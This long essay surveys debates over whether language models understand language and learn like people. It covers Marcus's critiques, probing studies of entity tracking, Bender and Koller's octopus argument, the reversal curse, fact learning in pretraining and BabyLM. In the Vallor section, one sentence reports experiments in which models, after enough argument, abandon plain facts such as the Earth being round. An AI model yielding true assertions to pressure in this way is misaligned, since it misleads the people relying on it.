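Of the possible meanings of learning like a human, contact with the world divided people most over GPT-2 and GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told The New Yorker in 2019 that if a machine like GPT-2 could perfectly predict the next word, that would be equivalent to understanding. The claim has some merit, because a program has to get a sum right to reliably predict the next word in a sentence that breaks off just before the total. When Marcus gave GPT-2 such a sentence, about putting two trophies on a table and adding one more, it continued with "five trophies".

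Marcus replied that prediction is only one part of comprehension. People read "blue" faster after "the sky is", but they also understand sentences they didn't predict. Shakespeare's audience probably didn't expect him to compare someone to a summer's day, but they still understood him. Marcus sees comprehension as interpretation, which means working out what has happened. For example, inferring that there are now three trophies on the table is different from predicting that a number comes next.

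The Shakespeare example shows that people can understand without predicting well. Sutskever claimed the converse, that a perfect predictor would understand. A model that says "five" doesn't refute this, because it isn't a perfect predictor. The weakness of his claim is that no real model predicts perfectly. Training rewards average success over all tokens, and in a thousand-word story about a burglary, perhaps one word depends on who has the key. A model could get that word wrong and still score very well.

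Experiments in small artificial worlds have had mixed results on whether models learn the structure behind their data. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (Drożdż and Heilbron, 2026) cites a model that predicted routes through a city almost perfectly although its internal map was incoherent, and others that predicted the paths of planets without recovering Newton's laws. But models trained on the moves of the board game Othello did develop an internal representation of the board.

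### Keeping track of a story

Marcus also wrote that tracking objects and events over time is central to how people understand language, and that it "lies outside the scope of GPT-2". Researchers could test this claim directly.

Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, tested whether BART and T5, two models pretrained on text alone, track changes in the situation a text describes. For example, if a chest contains only a key and you pick up the key, the chest is empty, though no sentence says so. In their main experiment, a text listed the contents of several beakers and then gave instructions to drain, pour or mix them. They fine-tuned the models to predict the next instruction, then trained a probe to read each beaker's final contents from the activations for the words that had first described that beaker.

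With T5, the probe gave the right answer for 75.5 per cent of the beakers, but assuming that nothing had changed already gave the right answer for 62.7 per cent. The probe got every beaker right in 14.3 per cent of texts, which that assumption never did. In a text adventure game with rooms, chests and keys, the probe recovered the complete situation 53.8 per cent of the time, compared with 9.7 per cent for assuming no change.

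To find out whether the models used this information, Li and colleagues took two texts that were identical except that one ended by draining the first beaker and the other by draining the second. They ran the model on the first text but swapped in the second text's activations for the second beaker. The combined activations represented both beakers as empty, which neither text described. T5 then wrote an instruction that made sense with both beakers empty 75.4 per cent of the time, compared with 37.9 and 29.1 per cent after the original texts. So a model trained only on text had at least a rough record of what the text described, and this record affected what it wrote.

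According to Drożdż and Heilbron, however, Najoung Kim and Sebastian Schuster found in 2023 that most of the probe's accuracy came from trivial cases. Kim and Schuster gave models a puzzle about objects moving between numbered boxes. Models trained only on text failed it, even with 175 billion weights. GPT-3.5, whose training had included a lot of program code, was the first to succeed. This evidence suggests that Marcus was right about GPT-2 and that his criticism also applied to GPT-3.

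Drożdż and Heilbron suspected that the puzzle was the problem, because it reads more like a program than a story. They wrote short stories in which characters carry things from place to place, and asked both people and models where an object ended up. People chose the right place 79.3 per cent of the time, with scores ranging from 89 per cent for the simplest stories to 76 per cent for the hardest they were given. A model with 410 million weights, about a quarter as many as GPT-2, did about as well as people when the test compared the probabilities it gave to a right and a wrong ending. Two models with about 70 billion weights made hardly any mistakes. Replacing the objects with invented words or unlikely things made little difference.

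The comparison somewhat favors the models, because people had 40 seconds to read a story and 15 to answer, whereas a network can use its activations for every word of the story when it answers. The base models also did no better than chance when they had to write the answer themselves. Marcus judged GPT-2 by what it wrote, so he could have missed this kind of ability, although the study did not test GPT-2.

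A correct answer also doesn't show that a model tracked the story as it unfolded. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, returned to the boxes task and trained probes on the activations just before the answer. In CodeLlama, a 13-billion-weight model, the probes correctly identified whether an object was in the box being asked about nearly 90 per cent of the time, but located the mentioned objects among all the boxes less than 30 per cent of the time. The model apparently doesn't track all the boxes throughout the story and gathers the information it needs when the question arrives.

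It also handles removals crudely, marking an object as removed without registering which box it was removed from. Tang and colleagues used this to predict when the model would fail. If the hat is in Box 3, "Remove the hat from Box 0" should change nothing, but CodeLlama omitted the hat from the contents of Box 3 in 84 per cent of such cases. Llama 3.1, with 70 billion weights, did so in 49 per cent. Cancelling the mark inside CodeLlama restored the hat to its answer in about two-thirds of the failures.

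The two kinds of model also differ in design. BART and T5 can process text in both directions, so their activations for a beaker's first mention can include information about what happens to it later. CodeLlama, like GPT-2, processes text only from left to right. A probe that combines activations from several sentences can also do some of the tracking itself, so *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations* (2026) separates what a single activation contains from what a decoder assembles from several.

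More recent models can also write the situation down as they go. *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar, 2025) found that GPT-4 and Llama 3 could track changes, especially when they wrote out their reasoning, while the previous generation often went wrong after a few steps. Marcus's claim is no longer true of what models can do. Models may still do this differently from people, but people don't always build a full picture either. Psychologists have found that readers often get by with a shallow one that is good enough.

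### The octopus on the cable

A model might keep perfect track of beakers without having any idea what a beaker is. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argued that every model trained only to predict text is in this position:

1. The meaning of an expression is its relation to something outside language, namely what speakers use it to communicate.
2. A language model's training data contain only form, which is to say the words themselves.
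3. Nobody can work out that relation from form alone.
4. So a language model cannot learn meaning.

They illustrate this with two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and connected by a telegraph cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. He knows no English, but he is very good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. One day he cuts the cable and answers in B's place. Small talk goes well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions, he replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B used to say that about similar messages. Then a bear chases A, who has only a few sticks and asks how to turn them into a weapon. The octopus has never come across a bear or a stick and can't help.

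The first objection is to Bender and Koller's definition of meaning. Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines think with a test of what they can do, and by that standard the octopus only needs to send the right words. *To Dissect an Octopus*, a long review of the debate, develops this reply but also points out that Bender and Koller never intended the story as a test. Bender said it was meant to show what is missing from the octopus's input. Their definition is a reasonable account of what people use language for, but it makes part of the conclusion true by definition, since an animal that has never encountered a coconut can't connect the word to one. The more interesting claim is that this lack must eventually show in what the octopus writes.

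The definition is also broader than the story suggests, because Bender and Koller allow that people can talk about abstract things such as bank accounts. A bank balance is little more than an entry in a record, so someone who reads enough bank statements has seen much of what the word "balance" refers to.

The claim that training data contain only form is easiest to dispute for computer code. Bender and Koller say that a model trained on all the programs on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, could not learn to run them, because it never sees what they do. Colleagues pointed out that shared code includes tests, such as a line stating that double(4) should equal 8. Bender and Koller accept that tests give the model weak contact with what the code does, but say that its makers would have to equip it to recognise them. *To Dissect an Octopus* answers that ordinary training already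 does this, because a model can best predict the 8 by working out what the program returns. This seems right, and English text has equivalents, such as arithmetic textbooks with the answers at the back.

Colour words are a problem for the premise that nobody can work out meaning from form. Suppose that the octopus has learned from the messages where each colour word falls between "light" and "dark", between "warm" and "cool", and between "saturated" and "washed out", without knowing what any of those words mean. He comes ashore and A shows him an example of each extreme. He can now pick out lavender without ever having been shown it, so he must have learned part of what the word means while he was still under water. Bender accepted that a learner could learn a lot from a small "toe hold" in the world combined with the patterns in language. The premise is much more plausible if it says only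 that a learner needs some contact with the world, but then the amount needed may be small.

Bender and Koller also appeal to research on children. Dutch children who watched German television did not pick up German. Babies in English-speaking families learned to tell Mandarin sounds apart after brief sessions with a Mandarin speaker, but not from Mandarin television or radio. These findings are good evidence that children need other people to learn a language, but they don't show that a learner with vastly more text does too. Children may manage with so little data because they have contact with other people.

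Experiments have not settled the matter. Bender and Koller told GPT-2 that a bear was chasing them and asked what to do with some sticks, and it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" Gwern later got reasonable advice about bears out of GPT-3, with some effort. But Bender and Koller claim that a sufficiently sensitive test would expose a text-only model's lack of understanding, and no number of passed tests can refute that. They say that if systems trained on unpaired texts in two languages translated as well as other systems, this might show that translation doesn't require understanding. The beaker experiment has a similar limit. Researchers found something in T5 that changes as the beakers do, but they supplied the connection to beakers when they labelled the probe's training data.

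*The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) cites a 2022 survey of language researchers. Of the 480 who answered, 51 per cent agreed that a model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language "in some non-trivial sense", and 49 per cent disagreed.

Mitchell and Krakauer put less weight on contact. They compare human understanding to a scientific theory, a compact account of causes that people build from little data and apply to new situations. A model might instead exploit statistical shortcuts. BERT came close to human scores on a test of judging arguments, but many of the answers could be predicted from words such as "not", and its score fell to chance when researchers removed those clues. Mitchell and Krakauer leave open whether a large enough collection of statistical patterns could amount to a new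 kind of understanding.

### Pictures and tools

Most leading models are no longer in the octopus's position. Bender and Koller described a second imaginary model, which trains on English text and a pile of photographs with nothing to connect the two. They thought it would be ridiculous to ask this model how many dogs in a picture are jumping. Developers now supply that connection by training models on pictures together with text about them. They also train models to write programs, run them and learn from the results, which the model in the GitHub example could not do.

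The premise that the training data contain only form is therefore false for these models. Bender and Koller said from the start that their argument doesn't cover such systems, and that a model could conceivably learn meaning to the extent that the additional data reflect what speakers intend. Their argument therefore doesn't rule out understanding in these models, but that doesn't show that the models understand.

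Marcus called it absurd to excuse GPT-2 for having only text, because people understand the six-word story "For sale: baby shoes, never worn" without an illustration. However, those people have seen babies and shoes, so they aren't relying on text alone.

A captioned photograph also gives a model much less than children get. Bender and Koller stress joint attention, in which a child and an adult attend to the same thing and both know it. In one experiment, toddlers learned an object's name from an adult who was looking at it with them, but not from a voice behind a screen. A user comes closer to joint attention by showing a model a photograph of an odd-looking tool and explaining what it is for, but the model's weights don't change during the conversation.

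### Vallor and Chalmers

In the summer of 2020, nine philosophers wrote short pieces about GPT-3 for a symposium, *Philosophers On GPT-3*, edited by Annette Zimmermann. David Chalmers was among the most open to machine understanding. He thought GPT-3's behaviour showed at least a weak form of intelligence and suggested a "potential mindless path" to general intelligence. He saw the main obstacle to understanding in GPT-3's failure to connect its words to perception or action. He expected such models to force people to split the concept of understanding into several. He also thought engineers might overcome the limits of language models by combining them with other mechanisms, as they have since begun to do.

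Shannon Vallor thinks understanding takes more than cameras and tools. In her fullest account, the later essay *The Thoughts The Civilized Keep*, she argues that it is lifelong work that people share, building and repairing the connections that hold their common world together. GPT-3 started afresh with every task, like someone thrown onto the slopes of Everest by a catapult. Vallor contrasts a songbird that copies a lullaby perfectly with a new father who sings, out of tune, a variation on the one his mother sang to him, because only the father's song draws on a shared history that gives lullabies their point.

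On this view, no single performance, however good, could show understanding. But Vallor also holds that this work has effects, and that GPT-3 failed in exactly the ways one would expect of a system that takes no part in it. For example, it reversed its position every few sentences in an essay on whether AI can be conscious. Her view can therefore be partly tested. Current models can keep to one position throughout an essay, so either they take some part in this work or essays don't require it. They are worse at holding a position under pressure from other people, an ability Vallor also counts as part of understanding. Sokol and colleagues ran dialogues in which every model, after enough argument, gave up or suspended its assertion of a plain fact, such as that the Earth is round.

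## How models and people learn facts

A machine could fail to learn like a human by needing more experience or by drawing fewer conclusions from it. Researchers can test both fairly easily with facts, because they can invent a person, write a sentence about her, and count how many times a model must be trained on the sentence before it can answer a question about her.

### Half a pass through the text

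Gwern pointed out that GPT-3 had trained for only about half an epoch (half of one full pass through its training text), so it saw most documents once or not at all. Yet it could write about many obscure subjects. Some of its admirers concluded that it could learn a whole concept in one training step, as an adult often understands a new word on first hearing it. They thought this answered the criticism that large networks only memorise.

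But a model trained only once on each document can still encounter the same fact many times. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, think it plausible that one pass through Wikipedia presents the capital of the United States 1,000 times, and one pass through a large crawl of the web a million times. Brown and colleagues also report that GPT-3's training included about three passes through Wikipedia. Training for half an epoch therefore doesn't show that GPT-3 learned anything from a single exposure, and nobody had counted how often its training text mentioned the obscure subjects.

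### What one training step does

Suppose a model has to complete "Daphne Barrington directed" with one of four film titles and has no idea which is right. It gives each title a score of 0 and turns the scores into probabilities:

p(title) = e^score / (sum of e^score over all four titles)

The four titles start with scores of 0, so each has a probability of 25 per cent. If the training text contains the first title, a step of size η raises that title's score by η × (1 − p), where p is its probability, and lowers each other title's score by η times that title's own probability. With η = 1, the scores become 0.75 for the first title and −0.25 for the rest, and the first title's probability rises to 48 per cent. In a real network, the scores depend on billions of weights. The step changes those weights slightly, and later steps on other text may reverse the change.

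In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) tracked how OLMo learned facts. OLMo is a language model whose makers had published versions from partway through its pretraining. The researchers wrote passages about invented things, such as the fortieth government of Mars, added them to the training text and continued the pretraining. Some passages appeared only once, while others appeared ten times, 100 steps apart, either word for word or paraphrased.

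After each exposure, the right words became more probable, and then the gain faded as the model trained on other text. The gain was largest for the exact sentence, smaller for a paraphrase of it, and smallest for conclusions that combined several sentences. Forgetting slowed with time, so that each tenfold increase in steps since the peak removed about the same share of the gain. Passages repeated word for word produced bigger gains than paraphrased ones, but the model also forgot them faster, and 2,000 steps into the experiment the two gains were about equal.

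A model's knowledge of a fact therefore builds up only if the fact appears again in training before the gain from the last exposure has faded. Chang and colleagues suggest that if a fact appears too rarely, the model will never be able to state it, however long training lasts. This would help explain why models make up the birthdays of little-known people.

An adult learns a new word faster than a baby partly because she already knows so much, but the OLMo language models did not learn facts faster after reading more. Versions that had read 1.5 trillion tokens gained no more from each exposure to a fact than versions that had read 170 billion, though a version with seven billion weights gained more than one with a billion. This result counts against the idea, held by GPT-3's admirers, that reading more had taught GPT-3 to learn facts faster. GPT-3 may still have learned more from each exposure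 because it is 25 times the size of the larger OLMo model.

### The reversal curse

A person who reads that Daphne Barrington directed "A Journey Through Time" can answer the question "Who directed 'A Journey Through Time'?" Training a language model on that sentence makes the title more probable after the name, but to answer the question, the model needs the name to become more probable after the title.

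Bayes' theorem does not guarantee this. It converts the probability of B given A into the probability of A given B, so here it links the chance that the title follows the name only to the chance that the name came before the title. The chance that the name comes after the title is a separate probability, because it belongs to a different sentence. In the example with four films, the step changed the scores of titles after one name but not the scores of names after a title. A real network uses many of the same weights for both, so a step might improve both, but only an experiment can show whether it does.

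Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on descriptions of invented celebrities. They gave 30 celebrities with the name always first and 30 with the description always first, each in 30 wordings. They also included other celebrities in both orders, so that the model could learn that facts often appear both ways round. These are the percentages of correct answers to newly worded prompts:

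| Order in training | Prompt in the same order | Prompt in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| Description, then name | 96.7 | 0.1 |

The 50.0 is lower than the 96.7 partly because a description is harder to reproduce exactly than a name. In the reverse direction, the right name was no more probable than a random one. The result was the same for smaller versions of GPT-3, for a Llama model, and with a much larger set of examples.

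Berglund and colleagues' second experiment tested GPT-4 on real celebrities and their parents. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When asked about the same pairs in reverse, it named the child only 33 per cent of the time, even though one right answer in ten attempts counted as a success. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. This is weaker evidence because they tested only pairs that GPT-4 had already got right in one direction, and because OpenAI may have trained it to withhold information about private people. However, Llama models without such training also did worse in reverse. Many people who have read the name of Tom Cruise's mother would not recognise it on its own either.

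The result with the invented celebrities is harder to dismiss. In this case, a difference in how the model learns changes what it knows, as the objection about learning requires. A person can recall a fact learned from one sentence in either direction, but a model fine-tuned on the same sentence can recall it in only one. The models can do the logic, because they easily reverse such statements when the statements are in the prompt.

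### Why training works in one direction

Berglund and colleagues suggest that a training step may change how the network represents the name, so that it carries information about the film. Changing the film's representation as well would be sensible, but the step doesn't reward that. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves a version of this for a simplified one-layer network. If the training examples all run in one direction, the trained network is no more likely to give the right answer than a wrong one in the other direction.

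Next-token prediction is only one way to train a network on text. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compares Llama with GLM, a model trained to fill gaps in text. On one reversal test, GLM got about 80 per cent right and Llama got 0 per cent. Changing how Llama was fine-tuned raised its score by about 70 points. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) concerns models that learn to restore words hidden anywhere in a text. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues keep next-token prediction but train the model on every text a second time with the words in reverse order, leaving names intact.

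All these methods sometimes make the network predict the name. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) find that a network can't answer in reverse unless it has been made to do this. They also find little sign that a network that succeeds has a single representation of the fact. Their measurements are consistent with two separate entries, one for each direction. On Davies's account, such a network would have two pieces of tacit knowledge, while a person seems to have one.

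### Current models

Models from late 2025 still did worse in reverse, but by much less. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as stored if the model could supply the missing item when given the article up to the point where the fact appears. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95 to 98 per cent of the facts. GPT-5 recalled 82.9 per cent of its stored facts when the question followed the order of the article and 74 per cent when the question reversed it. Twelve of the 13 models did worse on the reversed questions. When GPT-5 reasoned before answering, its gap shrank from nine percentage points to two.

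The gap vanished in multiple-choice questions, and Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have the link in both directions but have trouble recalling it in one. But the models may have the link in only one direction, which seems to explain the result just as well. One of the questions asks which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. If Oasis is among the options, the model can go from Oasis to the Boardwalk without any link from the club to the band. A model that reasons first can list bands from Manchester and check each one, as people do when they can't recall a name.

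These scores show how often users will run into the problem. Many of these facts appear on the web in both directions, so the scores don't show whether a model can reverse a fact it has seen in only one.

### A hundred thousand biographies

The wording of a fact matters as well as its order. In an earlier paper of the *Physics of Language Models* series, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) invented 100,000 people and trained small models from scratch on their biographies. Each six-sentence biography gave a person's birth date, birthplace, university, subject, employer and place of work. They then fine-tuned the models on questions about half of the people and tested them on the other half. By the time of the test, the models had been trained on everyone's biography and on questions of the same form.

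When trained on one biography per person, with the sentences always in the same order, the models could recite the text almost perfectly but answered only 9.7 per cent of the questions correctly. A larger model that had seen each biography 1,350 times did no better. Most of the correct answers were birth dates, which always came straight after the name. With five biographies per person, in different words and with the sentences shuffled, accuracy rose to 96.6 per cent. Rewording alone gave 41 per cent, and putting the same sentences in five different orders gave 70 per cent.

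In models trained on one biography per person, probes detected almost nothing about the employer in the activations right after the person's name. They could read the employer only at the word just before the employer's name. Such a model had learned something like "whoever was born on 2 October 1996 in Princeton and studied communications at MIT works at Meta", so a question that gave only the person's name contained too little for the model to answer. When the order of the facts varied, the person's name was the only cue that always came first, and probes could read all six facts before the biography had stated any of them. People who learn a poem by heart sometimes have to start from the beginning to find a line, but few readers of a short biography would need to do that to name the employer.

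A model doesn't need several wordings of every fact. When some people had several differently worded biographies, accuracy also rose for people with only one. With one biography per person, mixing questions about half of the people into the first stage of training gave 86.6 per cent accuracy on questions about the other half. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) cites evidence that small models trained on such biographies store and use facts in a similar way to large ones. If so, a model trained on the varied text of the web should use a fact that appeared in only one wording more accurately than these small models did.

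### How much fits in a weight

Allen-Zhu and Li used the same invented people to measure how much information a network can store. They counted in bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. A birth date had 200 years × 12 months × 28 days = 67,200 possible values, so storing one takes log₂ 67,200, or about 16 bits.

Models that had seen each fact 1,000 times stored about 2 bits per weight, regardless of their size and, with few exceptions, their design. Models with the GPT-2 design stored about 1 bit per weight after 100 exposures. A birth date therefore takes up the capacity of about eight weights after 1,000 exposures and 16 after 100, although it isn't confined to any particular eight or 16. By one estimate, a model with seven billion weights could hold more than English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks combined. The number of bits per weight is still uncertain,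 and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a 2025 measurement of about 3.6.

Filling a network to capacity took a thousand exposures to each fact, though a network with room to spare may learn a single fact from far fewer. Junk text in the training data raises the number needed. When seven out of every eight training tokens were junk, the network's capacity for facts seen 100 times fell to a twentieth of its level without junk. Marking the useful passages with a special token, much as a web address marks a page from Wikipedia, limited the drop to a half.

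### The same facts in the prompt

A language model can also learn a fact from its prompt, usually from a single exposure. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) compares this kind of learning with fine-tuning on the same information. The researchers either fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on a set of statements or put all or a large part of the set into its prompt.

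When the facts about Berglund and colleagues' celebrities were in the prompt, the model got nearly every reversed question right. When it was fine-tuned on those facts instead, it got nearly every one wrong, choosing names it had been trained to produce in answer to other descriptions. Guessing at random among the four names offered would have scored 25 per cent.

The difference was smaller for statements in nonsense words, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", and when the facts supported one another. One test used 110 real categories of animals and objects, with invented words in place of the real ones. Fine-tuning gave better than chance results on reversals in this test, perhaps because other facts also pointed to the answer. A model trained on "birds include eagles" may also have been trained on the fact that eagles have wings, which makes it more likely to call an eagle a bird.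 When the text gave only one fact about a category, having the text in the prompt hardly helped.

Lampinen and colleagues then asked a model to read the statements in its prompt and write down what followed from them, and added the results to the fine-tuning text. Fine-tuning on this expanded text worked about as well as putting the statements in the prompt, and sometimes better, even though the additions contained no new information about the invented world. A student who works out the consequences of a chapter before an exam does something similar. The study tested only one model and used mostly nonsense words, which may have made the prompt less effective than it would be with ordinary text.

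### Fast and slow memory

Children can learn something about a word from a single encounter. In an experiment published in 1978, the psychologists Susan Carey and Elsa Bartlett had an adult ask nursery school children for "the chromium tray, not the blue one", when the only other tray was olive green. Many children still remembered something about the word a week or more later, often only that it named a colour, and they took much longer to work out which colour. Younger children retain less. In 2008 Jessica Horst and Larissa Samuelson found that two-year-olds could pick out the object that a new word referred to but had mostly forgotten the word five minutes later, unless an adult had held the object up and named it. What a child learns from a first encounter with a word is therefore more like one of OLMo's small gains than GPT-3's admirers supposed, though it can last for weeks without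 a second encounter.

An influential theory explains this with two kinds of memory. The hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, records single episodes quickly. The cortex learns slowly from many experiences, which protects existing knowledge, and the hippocampus helps by replaying recent episodes to the cortex. *Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025) proposes that language models lack the kind of memory the hippocampus provides. Training changes the weights slowly, as experience changes the cortex. A model can use information in its prompt quickly and flexibly, but loses it when the conversation ends. Similarly, people with severe damage to the hippocampus can follow a conversation and recall old facts but soon forget what they have just heard.

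They connect the reversal curse with an old finding about rats. Rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty explored a maze and ignored the food and water in it. When they were put back in the maze hungry, they ran straight to the food, so they had learned where it was even though this wasn't useful to them at the time. A language model trained on "Plato taught Aristotle" learns to predict that sentence, and knowing the answer to "Who taught Aristotle?" doesn't help it do that. When the researchers gave a model the relevant training document again along with the question, it did much better. But they always supplied the right document, so the experiment shows how much a perfect memory for episodes would help, not whether a model could find the document by itself.

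Human recall depends on direction too. Most people are slow to recite the alphabet backwards, and in experiments people find it harder to recall lists of digits or words in reverse. But the psychologist Michael Kahana pointed out in 2002 that for pairs of unrelated words, people recall the first from the second about as well as the second from the first. Berglund and colleagues know of no human effect as stark as a score of zero.

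### Models that keep learning

Someone who starts a new job learns every day without forgetting how to read. Engineers call this continual learning. Neural networks are bad at it because training on new examples changes weights that older abilities also depend on. The simplest remedy is to keep mixing in old examples, which resembles the brain's replay of past experiences but requires storing the old data and training on it again.

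Continual learning already works in some narrow uses. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) tested it on models that predict when machines at Bosch need maintenance. The data covered 25 product configurations introduced over five years, and a model had to learn each new one without getting worse at those still in production. Methods designed for continual learning cut measures of cost by more than 40 per cent compared with alternatives such as plain fine-tuning.

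Continual learning is still a research problem for language models in late 2026. Companies mostly release a new version every few months, and some products save notes about a user as text and add them to later prompts. Neither method updates the deployed model's weights as it works. Model editing comes closer, but its changes often fail to carry over to new wordings. In October, EconoTimes' *DeepSeek Transcript Puts Continual Learning at Center of AI Research* (2026) reported on a record of a May investor meeting. In the record, Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, describes continual learning as central to the company's research. DeepSeek has not confirmed that the record is genuine.

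### Method or data

If a different training method removes a failure while the facts in the text stay the same, the old method was at least part of the cause. This is true of the reversal curse, much of which goes away when models are trained to fill in gaps or to read reversed text. It is also true of models' trouble using facts they have seen in only one wording, because mixing questions into training earlier let them use biographies they could previously only recite. Forgetting between exposures also comes from the method, as does a deployed model's inability to store what it learns in its weights, which more text before release would not fix.

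More varied text can still hide the first two failures almost completely. Training on five versions of each biography made the facts usable without any change in method. GPT-5 has only a small gap on reversed questions, probably in large part because the web often states facts both ways. People also remember a fact better after meeting it in several forms, but they depend less on this variety. The amount of text matters most for facts so rare that the model forgets one mention before it reaches the next.

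Adding text from the web is an inefficient way to fix this, because a few facts appear very often and most appear rarely. Golovneva and colleagues argue that for this reason the reversal curse would persist even if a model were trained on the entire internet. A developer can instead have a model reword rare documents and state their facts in both directions.

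## How models and children learn language

Nearly all children learn the grammar of the language spoken around them without needing to be taught the rules. Linguists and philosophers have long disagreed about how much of this ability children are born with. Language models became part of the dispute because they also learn grammar from examples, and engineers know what they built into the models before training.

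### Nativism, empiricism and the poverty of the stimulus

Nativists hold that the mind starts out with a good deal of structure. Marcus counts himself among them, in a tradition going back to Plato and Kant. Empiricists such as Locke hold that nearly all knowledge comes from experience. Neither view is absolute. A rabbit that lives with a child hears the same speech but learns no English, so the child must have some innate capacity that the rabbit lacks. And no nativist thinks that anyone is born knowing English.

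Chomsky's main argument for nativism about grammar goes by the name of the poverty of the stimulus, the stimulus being the speech that a child hears. A standard example concerns questions. English speakers turn "The boy who is smiling is tall" into "Is the boy who is smiling tall?" They treat "the boy who is smiling" as one unit and move the "is" that comes after it. This rule is hierarchical, because it depends on how words form phrases and phrases form larger phrases. A child could guess instead that the first "is" in the sentence moves. That linear rule works for "The boy is tall", but here it gives "Is the boy who smiling is tall?", a mistake that children hardly ever make. The argument runs like this:

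1. Children learn hierarchical rules.
2. The speech they hear also fits other rules, and sentences that would rule those out are rare.
3. Learners with no preference among the rules that fit would not all settle on the same one.
4. So children start with a preference for the right kind of rule.
5. That preference is innate and specific to language. Chomsky calls it universal grammar.

Linguists disagree about how rare the decisive sentences are. In 2002 Geoffrey Pullum and Barbara Scholz argued that they are more common than nativists had assumed. But it is hard to deny that children start with some preference, since no learner can generalize beyond its examples without an inductive bias.

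The last step needs its own argument, because a preference that helps with language might also help with music or with planning a meal. Language models are relevant here because if a network with no built-in grammar learns hierarchical rules from the speech a child hears, a bias specific to language isn't necessary.

### GPT-2 and Locke

Marcus chose GPT-2 to test Locke's idea of the mind as a blank slate because the model came so close to being one. He wrote in The Gradient that it had no universal grammar, no built-in categories of noun and verb, and none of the tree diagrams linguists use to show sentence structure. He listed fluency first among its strengths and said its sentences were almost always grammatical. He based his case against Locke on its failures in understanding and reasoning.

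Marcus may have been right about intelligence, but grammar was the nativists' best-known example, and GPT-2 did well on grammar. The blogger nostalgebraist had already made this point in 2019, in reply to earlier remarks by Marcus. In the 1990s, researchers had struggled to get networks to form even the English past tense. Children who overapply the -ed rule say "eated", whereas the networks produced blends such as "ated". GPT-2 wrote long sentences with correct verb agreement and properly nested clauses. Nostalgebraist argued that either GPT-2 had the structured representations that linguists think grammar requires, although nobody had put them there in a recognisable form, or a system can write grammatically without them.

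Under either possibility, engineers probably don't have to build in such structure explicitly. But nostalgebraist didn't side with Locke, because plainer networks had failed where the transformer succeeded. The blogger thought the transformer's architecture was itself a kind of innate structure and might even hold lessons about the brain. That architecture isn't specific to grammar, since transformers also work well on images. GPT-2's success is therefore evidence against the need for universal grammar, but not against the need for a suitable bias.

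### Chomsky, Piantadosi and Katzir

The argument reached a wider public in March 2023, when Chomsky and two co-authors wrote about ChatGPT in the New York Times. They contrasted it with the human mind, which they said needs only small amounts of information. They also held that such programs learn human languages and languages impossible for humans equally easily. The same month, Piantadosi published a paper arguing that language models refute Chomsky's approach, in part because they acquire grammar without starting from a universal grammar.

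Roni Katzir, a linguist at Tel Aviv University, replied that the models are useful tools but poor theories of human language. One of his objections was that a model supplies only probabilities, and a sentence can have a low probability either because it is ungrammatical or because its meaning is unlikely. "My aunt's trombone is allergic to Tuesdays" is grammatical but very unlikely. English speakers know that the grammar isn't what makes it odd, but it isn't obvious where a language model separates ungrammatical sentences from unlikely ones.

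### A million years of listening

*Baby Scale* (Feng, Tan and Frank, 2026) estimates that a child receives 10 million to 100 million words of input during early development. Large models often train on 1 trillion to 10 trillion words. A child who hears 10 million words a year would need a million years to hear 10 trillion.

Ten trillion words of text are a rich stimulus, containing many of the rare, decisive questions and grammar textbooks that explain them. Piantadosi's case is therefore weakest if it rests on the largest models. Those models show that a network can learn English grammar from text without a built-in grammar, but Chomsky's argument was about learning it from what a child hears.

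The BabyLM challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2023, tries to close this gap. Entrants train a language model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller division. The organisers supply a 100-million-word collection of text, though entrants may use their own. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 29 million words of the collection come from transcripts of conversations with children. The rest includes children's books, film subtitles and a simplified version of Wikipedia.

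A word limit restricts a model less if the model can read the same words hundreds of times. In 2024, entries that made more passes through their text tended to do better, which favoured teams with more computing power and was nothing like how children learn. Since the third edition, in 2025, the organisers have capped total exposure at ten times the word limit, normally ten passes. A model in the larger division can still process a billion words, counting repeats. In *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) accept that remembering speech may give a child something like a second hearing of it, but not hundreds.

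### Choosing between two sentences

The usual test of grammar for these models consists of minimal pairs, two sentences that differ in a single point of grammar:

- Mary likes her bike.
- Mary like her bike.

The tester computes the probability the model gives each whole sentence. The model gets the pair right if the grammatical sentence is more probable, so guessing scores 50 per cent. Comparing the two sentences partly answers Katzir's objection, because both are about Mary and her bike, and any oddity in their meaning affects both probabilities about equally.

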